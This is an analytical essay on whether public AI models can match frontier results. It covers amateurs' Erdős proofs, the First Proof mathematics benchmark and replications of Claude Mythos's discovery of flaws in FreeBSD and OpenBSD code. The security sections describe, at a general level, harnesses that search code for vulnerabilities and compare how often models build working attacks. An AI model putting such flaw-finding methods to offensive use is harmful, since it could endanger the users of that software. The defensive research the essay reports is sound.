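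A model solved the problem at an amateur's request, and trained people then established what it had done. This is more accurate than saying that an amateur solved it. Price is certainly an amateur, although Quanta Magazine reports that he studied some mathematics in college and left early. (He may still never have attended university, since a British "college" is often a school for 16- to 18-year-olds.) No expert helped the model find the proof. But Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify what the models give him, so on his own he would have had a long text that looked right.

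Lean reduces the need for experts but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem. As one commenter in pr337h4m's thread argued, a person who can't follow the mathematics can't confirm the match.

### Was it a lucky run?

Tao at first thought the model had in some sense been lucky to find the one approach that worked, and Will Sawin, another mathematician on the forum, also suspected some luck. People were running models thousands of times on Erdős problems and reporting mostly the successes. Tao suggested running the model on problem 1196 again without internet access, and asked anyone who did so to announce the attempt beforehand and report it even if it failed.

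Arb Research sent Tao ten runs of GPT-5.4 Pro. On a quick reading, Tao found that eight claimed a proof, while the other two only rated the conjecture plausible. Nine runs took between 38 and 67 minutes, and one of the two without a proof stopped after two minutes. If all eight proofs are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate on this problem is roughly 44% to 97%, which makes luck a poor explanation for Price's result. It also means Price's skill probably mattered little, because most people with the same subscription could have got a proof in two or three tries.

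The subscription did matter. One reader in the thread reported that the newer GPT-5.5 Pro produced a proof in 17 minutes, while another on the free plan got "no where close". A third got an answer in 20 minutes and wished to be "math smart to know if it worked". These are anecdotes, and the original proof was online by then, but they fit the rest of the story, in which anyone who could pay could get the text but far fewer people could tell whether it was any good.

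### How many problems did they try?

Price and Barreto began in late 2025 by giving a free version of ChatGPT open problems chosen at random from Bloom's site, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. An AI researcher then gave each of them a Pro subscription. Price usually ran a harness by hand, asking for a solution, pasting it into a fresh chat for checking, and repeating until the answer held up.

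Their first announcement was wrong. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof of problem 333, describing it as possibly the first problem a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that this was the second time he had been fooled this way. By 4 January 2026, the pair had a solution to problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody found an earlier one.

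Quanta Magazine reports that the amateurs give the models "batches" of problems but doesn't say how many in total, so their success rate is unknown. Systematic tests by professionals offer a rough guide. One Google DeepMind team ran its Gemini model on 700 problems marked "open"; it solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Another team solved 9 of 353, close to the best rate that Adamczewski and Bloom found, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

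If an amateur has a 9 in 353 chance of solving each problem, and the problems are independent, someone who tries 40 of them has about a 64% chance of solving at least one. A hobbyist could try that many in a few free months, so a handful of amateur successes is roughly what one would expect even if the models fail on nearly every problem. The DeepMind teams used different models and harnesses, though, so the true chance per problem for Price and Barreto could be several times higher or lower.

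### Other amateurs

Like Price, others outside professional mathematics have gotten new results this way. According to Signpost News, Neel Somani, a quantitative researcher, got GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 397. The most ambitious case, which is more recent, comes from Dan Abramov, a programmer and self-described "math noob". *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture* (Abramov, 2026) describes how AI proved a conjecture that John Conway had posed 50 years earlier.

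When two products of ordinary whole numbers are equal, both can be broken down into the same factors. For example, 10 × 21 and 6 × 35 are both equal to 2 × 3 × 5 × 7. Conway conjectured that this is also true of the omnific integers, the whole numbers of a much larger system that includes infinite quantities.

| Result | Who asked | Model | Trained people and checking tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős 728, January 2026 | Price and Barreto | GPT-5.2 Pro | Barreto's own training; the AI tool Aristotle for a Lean check |
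| Erdős 397, early 2026 | Somani | GPT-5.2 Pro | Tao validated the proof; Aristotle for Lean |
| Erdős 1196, April 2026 | Price | GPT-5.4 Pro | Barreto, Lichtman, Tao and others; Lean check |
| Conway's refinement conjecture, September 2026 | Abramov | Claude chose the problem | A few people who know Lean and the field read the formal statement |

Abramov's experience was very different from Price's. Simply telling the AI to solve the conjecture failed, and the proof took a month of free time and what Abramov calls a "boatload" of tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). Recent work by specialists had also reduced the conjecture to a question about infinite series, which is partly why Claude picked it. But no expert had to steer the search or read the proof, because Lean checked it. Abramov's case is therefore better evidence than problem 1196 that an amateur can complete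 a long piece of mathematics. It is weaker evidence about people who aren't programmers, since managing AI output in a formal language for a month takes much the same skills as software work.

Other contributors are hard to classify. Wouter van Doorn works for a customer service company but nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics. He says the ideas in many of his recent papers came from AI, and that he simplifies and generalises them until other people can read them. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and one of the forum's busiest members, used GPT to sharpen the bound in problem 1196. Calling them novices would exaggerate how much a model can help someone who has never read a proof.

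In the spring, Bloom was surprised that most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models rather than from the AI companies. But he also says people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI wrote the proof, checked it and drafted the text, and he expects no human will ever read them. A similar problem arose in February with First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians posed to AI, when entrants without the relevant expertise couldn't tell which of their proofs were sound. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, said in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that a model will come up with a solution "90 percent of the time" and sound confident about it.

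### A shared wrong turn, or a lack of effort?

According to Tao, the specialists who worked on problem 1196 all started with the same unhelpful move. He first described this move as translating the problem into continuous mathematics. Sawin objected on Bloom's page that the earlier arguments about general primitive sets, from Erdős's to Lichtman's, weren't continuous. Tao then rephrased his explanation, saying that the old methods mostly tracked a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new one tracks all its prime factors.

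Lichtman's account supports the revised version. His 2022 proof also used the second-largest prime factor, and he had long wanted to extend it to the *k* largest, but that led to an optimisation problem in *k* dimensions that looked very complicated. He had been asking contacts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about it, with mixed results for small *k*. Lichtman asked about his own approach and stayed stuck, while Price, who had no approach to suggest, gave a model only the question and got a proof. Lichtman's contacts may have used weaker models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

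The rival explanation is that AI does well on Erdős problems because few people ever worked on them. This is clearly true of many problems on the list. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's warning in January that their difficulty varies by "several orders of magnitude" and that many of the easier ones had never been seriously studied. By February, AI tools had helped mark about 100 problems as solved, mostly by finding existing solutions. OpenAI's mistaken announcement of October 2025 came from confusing unsolved problems with ones whose solutions nobody had looked up.

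Problem 1196 doesn't fit that description as well. Tao's blog post on *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* ranks it among the best-known open problems about primitive sets, and partial results go back decades. But a problem can be famous within a very small field. If only a handful of people work on primitive sets, and they all learn the subject from the same 1935 argument, then their shared habit has nearly the same effect as a shortage of effort. One more mathematician, from a different background, might have been enough to solve it. In 1966, the year of the conjecture, David Lubell used the same kind of chain argument in a short proof of a theorem about families of sets. The "Lubell method" appears by name in many of Arb Research's runs.

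Researchers could test the two explanations by running GPT-5.4 Pro many times, giving it only the problem in half the runs and adding Lichtman's papers in the other half. If the specialists' approach is misleading, the success rate with the papers should fall well below eight in ten. If the problem only needed more attention, the papers should not lower the success rate and might raise it. The same design would work with human mathematicians from neighbouring fields, on a problem whose solution isn't public yet.

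The whole list of Erdős problems could also serve as evidence if someone counted the serious attempts on each problem before 2025 and recorded every AI attempt, including the failures. If neglect explains the AI successes, they should cluster among the problems that people had hardly touched. The cycle double cover conjecture already counts against neglect as a general explanation, since Noga Alon of Princeton told Scientific American that it had received considerable attention and that the proof was surprisingly short. Neglect is still the more likely explanation for problem 728 and most of the other early successes. For problem 1196, I lean towards the explanation that everyone in a small field took the same wrong turn.

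## Can the public get the results that the AI companies get?

Within two months of getting his proof of problem 1196, Liam Price was working with professional mathematicians, most of them at ETH Zürich, on a harness called ProofCouncil, which calls only models that anyone can pay to use. In October 2026 it proved nine out of ten unpublished research problems in a test called First Proof. In the first round, eight months earlier, the organisers got only two correct proofs from public models, while OpenAI and Google got about eight between them from systems that outsiders couldn't run.

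So members of the public can now get research-level proofs that they mostly couldn't get in February, at least for problems of this size. But they have to pay, and the one downloadable model in the October test failed on every problem. We mostly don't know whether the public could have got the most famous results, such as the unit distance disproof, because no outsider seems to have published an attempt to repeat the discoveries.

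### The February gap

First Proof started as an informal experiment. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten lemmas, small theorems that help to prove a bigger one, from their own research. They had already proved each lemma in at most five pages, and they kept the proofs encrypted until the night of 13 February. Until then, anybody could try the problems with any AI system.

The secrecy was meant to prevent contamination, and it mostly did. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that a nearly identical proof of problem 9 turned out to exist already, and that an archived copy of one author's website contained a sketch for problem 1. In the organisers' own tests, public models wrote a confident-sounding proof for every problem, but only the proofs of problems 9 and 10 were correct.

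The companies did better. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI rates five of an internal model's proofs, for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, as very likely correct. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report six proofs from a Google DeepMind research agent, for problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Together, the two sets cover eight different problems. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, an outside team of Armstrong, Kempe and Munos reported a proof of problem 3, which neither company had solved, but they were still auditing it. Harvard FAS gives a more cautious collective total of six or more.

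The organisers' tests and the companies' attempts differed in the user, model, harness, hints and budget, so any of these could explain the gap. The best evidence that the model mattered comes from OpenAI, whose model was still in training. At the start of the week it could solve problems 9 and 10, the same two that the public models had solved. As training continued, it solved at least three more, by OpenAI's estimate.

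But OpenAI's staff also helped the model. They sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful, asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. Feng and colleagues gave their agent no help while it worked, and they published the prompts and outputs. They did use their own expertise to pick a preferred answer from two versions of the agent, and they acknowledge that choosing among attempts this way can be "a potentially huge performance advantage".

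One of Google's two versions used the same underlying model as Gemini 3 Deep Think, which was already public. It proved four problems, twice as many as the organisers got from public models, so the harness may have added about two. The organisers may have tested an older Deep Think, though, which would make the harness look more useful than it was. The other version proved five if we count problem 8, but two of the seven experts Google consulted thought that proof was incomplete. Money probably mattered too. Feng and colleagues don't give a cost in dollars, but problem 7 took about ten times as much computing as anything they had previously seen the agent use.

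The companies also judged their own work. OpenAI first thought its proof of problem 2 was right, then withdrew the claim. With so many differences, nobody can say how much of the gap came from the unreleased models.

### Testing every system in the same way

The organisers removed most of these differences in the June round. They accepted only code that called models available to the public by 28 May, because they wanted to tell mathematicians about tools that mathematicians could use themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They ran the code themselves on rented servers. Each system received the ten problems once and had 24 hours to answer, with no human input.

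About 30 specialists then graded the answers, which were labeled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger so that the graders didn't know which system had written each one. Two or three specialists read each answer. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was sure that a specialist could fix it without anyone having to check the fix. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

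OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in First Proof without a harness, using a prompt that a novice could have written. The prompt included a request for a complete and rigorous proof and an instruction to work very hard, but no mathematics apart from the question. Specialists worded the problems carefully and judged the answers, but prompting the model took no mathematical skill, which makes First Proof more relevant to non-experts than it first appears.

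First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes the October round, which kept the main rules but raised the maximum length of the human proofs from 8 pages to 12. Graders now scored correctness from −1 to 1, so that a wrong answer would score lower than no answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct, and also tabulates the June grades. The October costs come from First Proof's announcement (2026), which gives them for three of the five systems.

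| Round | System | Main models | Solved, out of 10 | Cost for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| June | UCLA harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| June | No harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| June | Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | About $1,014 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 | $1,888 |
| October | No harness | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
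| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | – |
| October | Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | – |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 | About $2,000 |

In June, each of seven problems was solved by at least one system, and in October each of the ten was. Two of the June scores, ProofCouncil's and Momus's, are probably too low. A technical fault left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6, which may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with solving "six or seven". The Princeton team reported that timeouts had corrupted several of Momus's calls.

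A harness doesn't always help. ProofCouncil beat the plain OpenAI model in both rounds, but the UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as plain GPT-5.5 Pro in June and solved the same five problems. In October, MerLean had access to GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone. Siege withheld five answers, as the new scoring encouraged, and only three of the five it submitted were correct.

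The UCLA team, which includes Terence Tao, has since built a new harness called Ansatz. In September Jiang and colleagues ran it on the June problems with GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved eight in full on the first pass and a ninth after the operators lifted the time limit and made the system seek strategic advice. Four cut-down versions, each missing one component, solved between six and eight with the same model. These versions also had fewer copies of the model working at once, so the experiment can't show which component mattered. Another model, rather than experts, graded the results, and the solutions had been on the web since June, though Jiang and colleagues turned off web access. Even so, the scores suggest that someone using a public model can solve several more or fewer problems out of ten depending on the harness and how long it runs.

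### Why the scores don't make a trend

Public AI solved two problems in February, seven in June and ten in October, but part of that rise is an artefact. The February figure comes from the organisers' own tests of public models, while the later ones count a problem as solved if any of four or five systems solved it. Plain OpenAI models are easier to compare, and they went from five in June to seven in October. With only ten problems in each round, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 19% to 81% for the June score and from 35% to 93% for the October score, so the difference of two could easily be luck in the choice of problems.

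The problems also change from round to round, depending on what current models can solve. In late April, contributors to the June round tried their candidate problems on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes, and those models solved none of the ten that the organisers chose. If each round leaves out the problems that current models can already solve, models could improve a great deal and still get the same score every time.

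The direct effect of this screening was small in June, because the organisers dropped only two candidates at that stage. If GPT-5.5 Pro would have solved both, it would have scored seven out of twelve instead of five out of ten. The indirect effect could be larger, because the organisers had asked for problems that need a "nonstandard insight", and mathematicians presumably change their idea of what is non-standard for a machine as the machines improve.

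The organisers also cannot correct for this by matching the difficulty of the problems, since human effort is a poor guide to whether a model can solve a problem. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months of serious work on the research that produced problem 6. GPT-5.5 Pro produced a proof for $11, and all three referees called it essentially flawless. The contributors of problem 8 expected that an advanced graduate student could solve it, but all four systems failed. Systems did best when the literature contained something similar. Three of them solved problem 2 by adapting a proof that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had published for a related problem.

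*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes First Proof as probably the most comprehensive picture available to research mathematicians, but adds that it has not run long enough to extrapolate from. Comparisons within a round are much safer, since all the systems had the same problems and grading process. The difference in October between nine for ProofCouncil and none for the open-weight model is therefore more informative than the difference between any two rounds.

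### Has anyone repeated the famous results?

First Proof's problems are modest by design, so its results don't rule out that the companies keep their most impressive abilities to themselves. The clearest case is the unit distance disproof of May 2026, which came from an internal model. Erdős had conjectured that the maximum number of unit distances among *n* points grows barely faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with about *n*^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number. Any such δ, however small, contradicts the conjecture. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

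The table compares this disproof with two famous results from models that the public could use, and with Price's.

| Result | Model | Public at the time? | Prompt published? | Discovery repeated by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof | Internal OpenAI model | No | No | No known case |
| Cycle double cover proof | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes | No known case |
| Jacobian counterexample | Claude Fable 5 | Yes | No | Only with hints taken from the answer |
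| Erdős problem 1196 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes: eight of Arb Research's ten runs claimed a proof |

The least famous result has by far the best evidence that other people can reproduce it. The cycle double cover proof should be the next easiest to test, because its prompt is public, but someone who pastes that prompt into an ordinary chat window may not get the 64 agents and eight hours of work it specifies. OpenAI's parallel discovery of the Jacobian counterexample is weak evidence of what the public can do, because it came from an internal model. Publishing prompts is still uncommon. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (*On mass-produced math*, 2026) found published prompts for only ten of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October.

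It is hard to test whether the public could have found the unit distance disproof. Public models from before May 2026 may be too weak. Later ones may be strong enough, but the disproof has been online since May and could be in their training data, so they may have seen it even if web search is turned off. The same problem will arise whenever a company announces a result from an internal model and releases a model of similar strength months later. If someone reproduces the result with the public model, it will be unclear whether the model solved the problem or had already seen the answer. A better test would give the new public model a fresh problem of similar difficulty, as First Proof does with smaller problems.

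Outsiders get new results without copying the companies' runs. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days* (2026) describes LuminaBench, a project that used OpenAI's model to resolve 15 open problems and checked the proofs in Lean. This is good evidence that outsiders can produce new mathematics with AI, but weaker evidence that they could match the companies' most celebrated results.

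### Models that anyone can download

All the successful systems in the October round depended on models that a company runs on its own computers and can withdraw, restrict or make more expensive. An open-weight model is public in a stronger sense, because nobody can take it back once people have downloaded it.

Researchers usually express the gap between closed and open-weight models as a lag, or how long ago the best closed models were as good as the best open-weight model is now. According to First Proof, Epoch AI put the lag at about four months across general benchmarks in May 2026.

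The October round points to a much longer lag in research mathematics. Every answer from Humanize, the system built on Kimi K3, contained major errors, and reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. If they were right, the lag in October was more than ten months. But Humanize's score of zero is hard to interpret, because it would be the same whether the system nearly solved several problems or came close to solving none. The test also included only one open-weight system. MerLean's low score shows that a system can do much worse than its underlying model, so Humanize's harness may have caused some of the errors.

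One likely reason the lag depends on the field is that a small error rate matters much more in a long proof than on a typical benchmark question. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and a single bad step ruins it. Two models that get each step right 99% and 97% of the time would score almost the same on a test of single steps. But if the errors are independent, the first would produce a sound proof about 61% of the time and the second only 22%.

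Another possible reason is that developers can train their models for popular benchmarks but can't prepare for an unpublished lemma in the same way. Companies may also put more effort into some abilities than others, and some abilities may be easier for competitors to copy. None of these explanations has much direct evidence yet. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

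Both estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that are already on sale. Open-weight models must be further behind the companies' internal models, by however long each company waits before releasing a model.

### What money buys

In October, GPT-6 Astra cost $36 to run on ten problems, or about $5 for each correct proof, which a hobbyist can easily afford. ProofCouncil's nine proofs cost about $210 each. It solved two more problems than Astra alone but cost $1,852 more, or more than $900 for each additional problem. Prices are falling. In June, ProofCouncil had cost about $3,200 and GPT-5.5 Pro alone had cost $117.

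Much of the money goes on failures. In June ProofCouncil spent $36 solving problem 9 and $951 failing to solve problem 4. About three-fifths of its bill went on the three problems for which it submitted failing answers. A university group can spread that risk over many problems, but someone interested in a single conjecture may spend $951 and get nothing usable.

A non-expert arguably has more reason than an expert to pay for the better system. Anyone who bought all ten of Astra's answers in October got three bad ones. A specialist might spot them quickly and lose only some time, but a novice can't tell which three they are. With ProofCouncil, only one of the ten would have been bad, so the extra $1,852 partly buys a novice a better chance that any particular proof is right.

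First Proof warns that access to computing power may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. Abouzaid and colleagues had already hinted at this in June by calling public models "in principle available" to mathematicians and adding in a footnote, "Given sufficient funding." OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes an offer to give 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to the company's best ChatGPT models. That should help many professionals, but an amateur like Price may not qualify. Free ChatGPT access also doesn't cover the cost of a harness that calls several companies' models.

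Open-weight models don't remove the cost either. The weights are free to download, but when the Humanize team ran Kimi K3 themselves, the October test still cost about $2,000, more than ProofCouncil's nine correct proofs cost. None of these figures include grading, for which First Proof brought together about 30 specialists for two days in each round.

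## Could cheap models find the software flaws that Claude Mythos found?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as a model that could find unknown security flaws in software and build attacks that use them. Anthropic called it too capable to release, but later sold a version as Fable 5. Within ten days of the announcement, three security firms had tested whether models that anyone can use would find the same flaws.

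Cheap models found some of the flaws that Mythos found, but only after a person had picked out the file or function to examine. They have since found other flaws in whole codebases, so Mythos isn't the only model that can do this. But nobody has shown a cheap model finding the subtler of Anthropic's two best-known examples without that help, and none of the three firms built a working attack in its tests.

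### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair important software. Anthropic said it restricted the model because similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who wouldn't use them safely. It wanted defenders to have access first, and said it needed better safeguards before offering such a model to everyone.

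Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws, but over 99% of them had not yet been fixed, so it could describe only a few. Two of these, one in each of the free operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD, became the standard tests for everyone else. The 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw is a familiar kind of mistake, in which a program copies data from the network without checking that it fits. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is much subtler because it depends on several small errors that are harmless on their own.

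*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple search. The model first ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Many copies then worked in parallel, each starting from a different file with a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. Each copy could read the code, run the program and test its guesses, and a final copy filtered out trivial reports. On OpenBSD, a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

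Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. This is the most direct evidence about novices in the dispute, since specialists ran the later replications. But it is an anecdote about people who work at an AI company, and it doesn't include the total number of attempts.

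Anthropic was more worried by the attacks Mythos built than by the flaws it found, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Opus 4.6, the company's best public model at the time, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic had already said that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, so replications that only look for flaws don't test the company's main reason for caution.

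Access has widened since then. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and since October security professionals have been able to apply for a newer version. But *Code-Augur* (2026), which presents a rival flaw-finding system, says that Fable's safeguards block security research. Members of the public can therefore buy the model but can't use it to find software flaws.

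### Eight models and two flaws

AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws, replied within two days. Fort describes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* how the firm extracted the function (a named block of code that does one job) containing each flaw and showed it to eight small or cheap models. Each model got a single question and could not use tools or run anything.

All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, recovered the full chain of reasoning, while Kimi K2, also open-weight, recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

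AISLE gave the models more help than just choosing the function for them to examine. For the FreeBSD flaw, it explained what the function was for and which value came from the network. For the OpenBSD flaw, it told them to consider the kind of arithmetic that caused the flaw. Fort acknowledges that these results are an upper bound on how well the models would do in an unaided search.

### Repaired code and false alarms

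A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE followed up by showing both versions to its models, six of which completed three runs on each.

The six models flagged the flawed function in all 18 runs, giving a sensitivity (the share of flawed code flagged) of 100%. They cleared the repaired function in only 6 of 18 runs, giving a specificity (the share of sound code cleared) of 33%. GPT-OSS-120b cleared it in all three of its runs, Qwen3 32B in two and Codestral in one.

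The other three models called the function flawed every time, even when the flaw had been repaired. Their success in the original test is therefore no evidence that they could tell the flawed version from the repaired one, although several of them described the flaw accurately when it was there.

False alarms matter much more in a search than in a test on one function. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, of which one is flawed, and a model always flags the flawed one but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It will raise about 50 false alarms and one real one, so only about 2% of its alarms will be real. If a share *p* of functions is flawed and the model has sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is *sp*/(*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1%.

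AISLE's models had a false-alarm rate of 67% on the repaired function, which would mean 666 false alarms in the same program. That is probably too pessimistic, because the repaired function looks almost exactly like the flawed one, and most functions don't. Showing a model only the flawed function rules out false alarms, since there is no sound code to flag. It also leaves out the cost of Anthropic's other 999 runs and counts only the $50 run that found the flaw.

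### Giving models the whole file

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the choice of function had mattered. Semgrep gave five models either the whole file or just the flawed function, with a plain request to find the vulnerability, and ran each test eight times. The models were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus.

When given the whole OpenBSD file, the models never fully explained the flaw in 40 runs, and they named the right function as their main finding only once. They did slightly better with the whole FreeBSD file. GPT-5.4 listed the right function first in two of eight runs, and Opus 4.6 listed it in seven, but always after something else. When given only the function, Opus and GPT-5.4 recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time. For the OpenBSD function, Opus gave all three parts of the explanation in one run and two parts in the other seven.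 Semgrep's summary, that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints", is harsher than these results justify.

Vidoc Security got better results from whole files by changing the harness. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the firm reports using an open-source coding agent with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The model first divided the file into chunks, then a separate agent examined each chunk and could look at other files. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, an encryption library, in three runs out of three. Only Opus found the OpenBSD flaw, also in three runs out of three. Both models only partly identified flaws in FFmpeg, which processes video, and in wolfSSL, another encryption library.

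Opus 4.6 found the flaw in the OpenBSD file in none of Semgrep's eight runs but in all three of Vidoc's. That difference is too large to put down to luck, and the obvious explanation is that Vidoc's test divided the file into chunks, although each firm scored its own runs. The FreeBSD file produced 42 chunks in Vidoc's test, and Vidoc doesn't report how many flaws the agents flagged in the 41 chunks other than the one with the known flaw.

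A stricter academic test had worse results. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the right file for each of six flaws, with no hints. Each model had three attempts per flaw, and only 6 of the 54 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 had five of the successes, and no model found the OpenBSD flaw. Models usually failed by settling early on something else in the file that looked suspicious. But each stage had a 15-minute limit, and the model labeled Claude Opus 4.7 has the identifier of Opus 4, from May 2025, so the Claude result may describe a model that was a year old.

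| Test | Same as Anthropic's search | Different from it |
|---|---|---|
| AISLE, first test | The flawed code | Function chosen in advance; hints; one question; no tools |
| Semgrep, whole file | The flawed file; a general request | File chosen in advance; eight runs per model |
| Semgrep, single function | The flawed code; a general request | Function chosen in advance; eight runs per model |
| Vidoc | The flawed file; an agent that could explore; repeated runs | File chosen in advance; divided into chunks; three runs; no attempt at the full attack |
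| David and Gervais | The flawed file; an agent that could explore; no hints | File chosen in advance; read-only access; short time limit |

All of these tests also deliberately used different models from Anthropic's, and none let the model choose which of a project's files to examine. With so few runs, a failure is weak evidence that a model can't find a flaw, because a model that rarely finds it could still do so in a search as large as Anthropic's.

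### The system or the model?

Fort answers Anthropic that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model". He means the harness that chooses the code, checks the findings and discards the bad ones, and the security expertise of the people who build it. In his view, a good harness would give the model small pieces of code anyway, so AISLE's test skipped a step that ordinary engineering can supply.

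Semgrep replies that finding a flaw is far harder than verifying one. It notes that when the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, vendors rushed to show that their tools could find it too. Finding a known flaw doesn't show how many false alarms someone would have had to read first.

AISLE, Vidoc, Semgrep and Anthropic all have a commercial interest in the answer. The first three sell security products. AISLE's is a system built around other companies' models, and Vidoc ends its post by recommending its own product. Semgrep concludes that models work better when conventional software first picks out suspicious code, a result it calls "not unwelcome to Semgrep". Anthropic benefits if customers think Mythos, its restricted model, is unique, and it set the model's price at five times that of Opus 4.6. These interests are a good reason to prefer tests in which somebody else judged the findings,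 though they don't make any of the numbers wrong.

AISLE soon tried the missing step. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a small program that sends every file in a project to a cheap model, asks for possible flaws, and then has the model challenge its own findings over several rounds. AISLE ran it on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings survived, and the team reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked. Several were real flaws, including a memory error about 26 years old. Model use for all the experiments cost under $100, not counting the reviewers' time.

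This is good evidence that cheap models can find new flaws without anyone choosing which code they examine. It is weaker evidence that they can find the flaws in Anthropic's examples. AISLE found the FreeBSD flaw again with this program, but Fort doesn't claim to have found the OpenBSD one.

The new program's extra rounds seem to have reduced false alarms partly by making the models miss the real flaw more often. Three models took part in both of AISLE's tests with repaired code. In the first test, they were right in nine of nine runs on the flawed FreeBSD code and five of nine on the repaired code. With the new program, they were right in six of nine runs on the flawed code and eight of nine on the repaired code. The comparison is rough because the second test used the whole file and counted only findings about this particular flaw.

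The blogger clearbluejar, who teaches a course on this kind of work, measured the remaining false alarms in *System Over Model, Tested*. The test ran AISLE's program on about 50 FreeBSD files with the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. The program flagged 157 possible flaws, and 30 survived the checks. clearbluejar read all 30 and found that only one was real, and it wasn't the famous one. Gemma found the famous flaw 17 times out of 17 when clearbluejar rescanned only the file containing it, so the earlier miss was bad luck, unlike the false alarms. An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach the code cut the 30 findings to five. It also kept the famous flaw when clearbluejar put it back in, though clearbluejar already knew the answer when designing the step.

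Mythos appears to do much better on false alarms. According to Anthropic figures cited by Davi Ottenheimer, a critic of the company, people checked 1,752 of the model's findings and confirmed 90.6% of them. Some of that advantage comes from running the program to see whether it crashes, which public models can also do. Carlini and colleagues say that Opus 4.6 had earlier sent Firefox 112 reports checked this way, all of them genuine. Fort therefore has a strong case that the harness matters for false alarms. The OpenBSD results support Anthropic's case better, because models that did equally well on the easy flaw differed enormously on the hard one.

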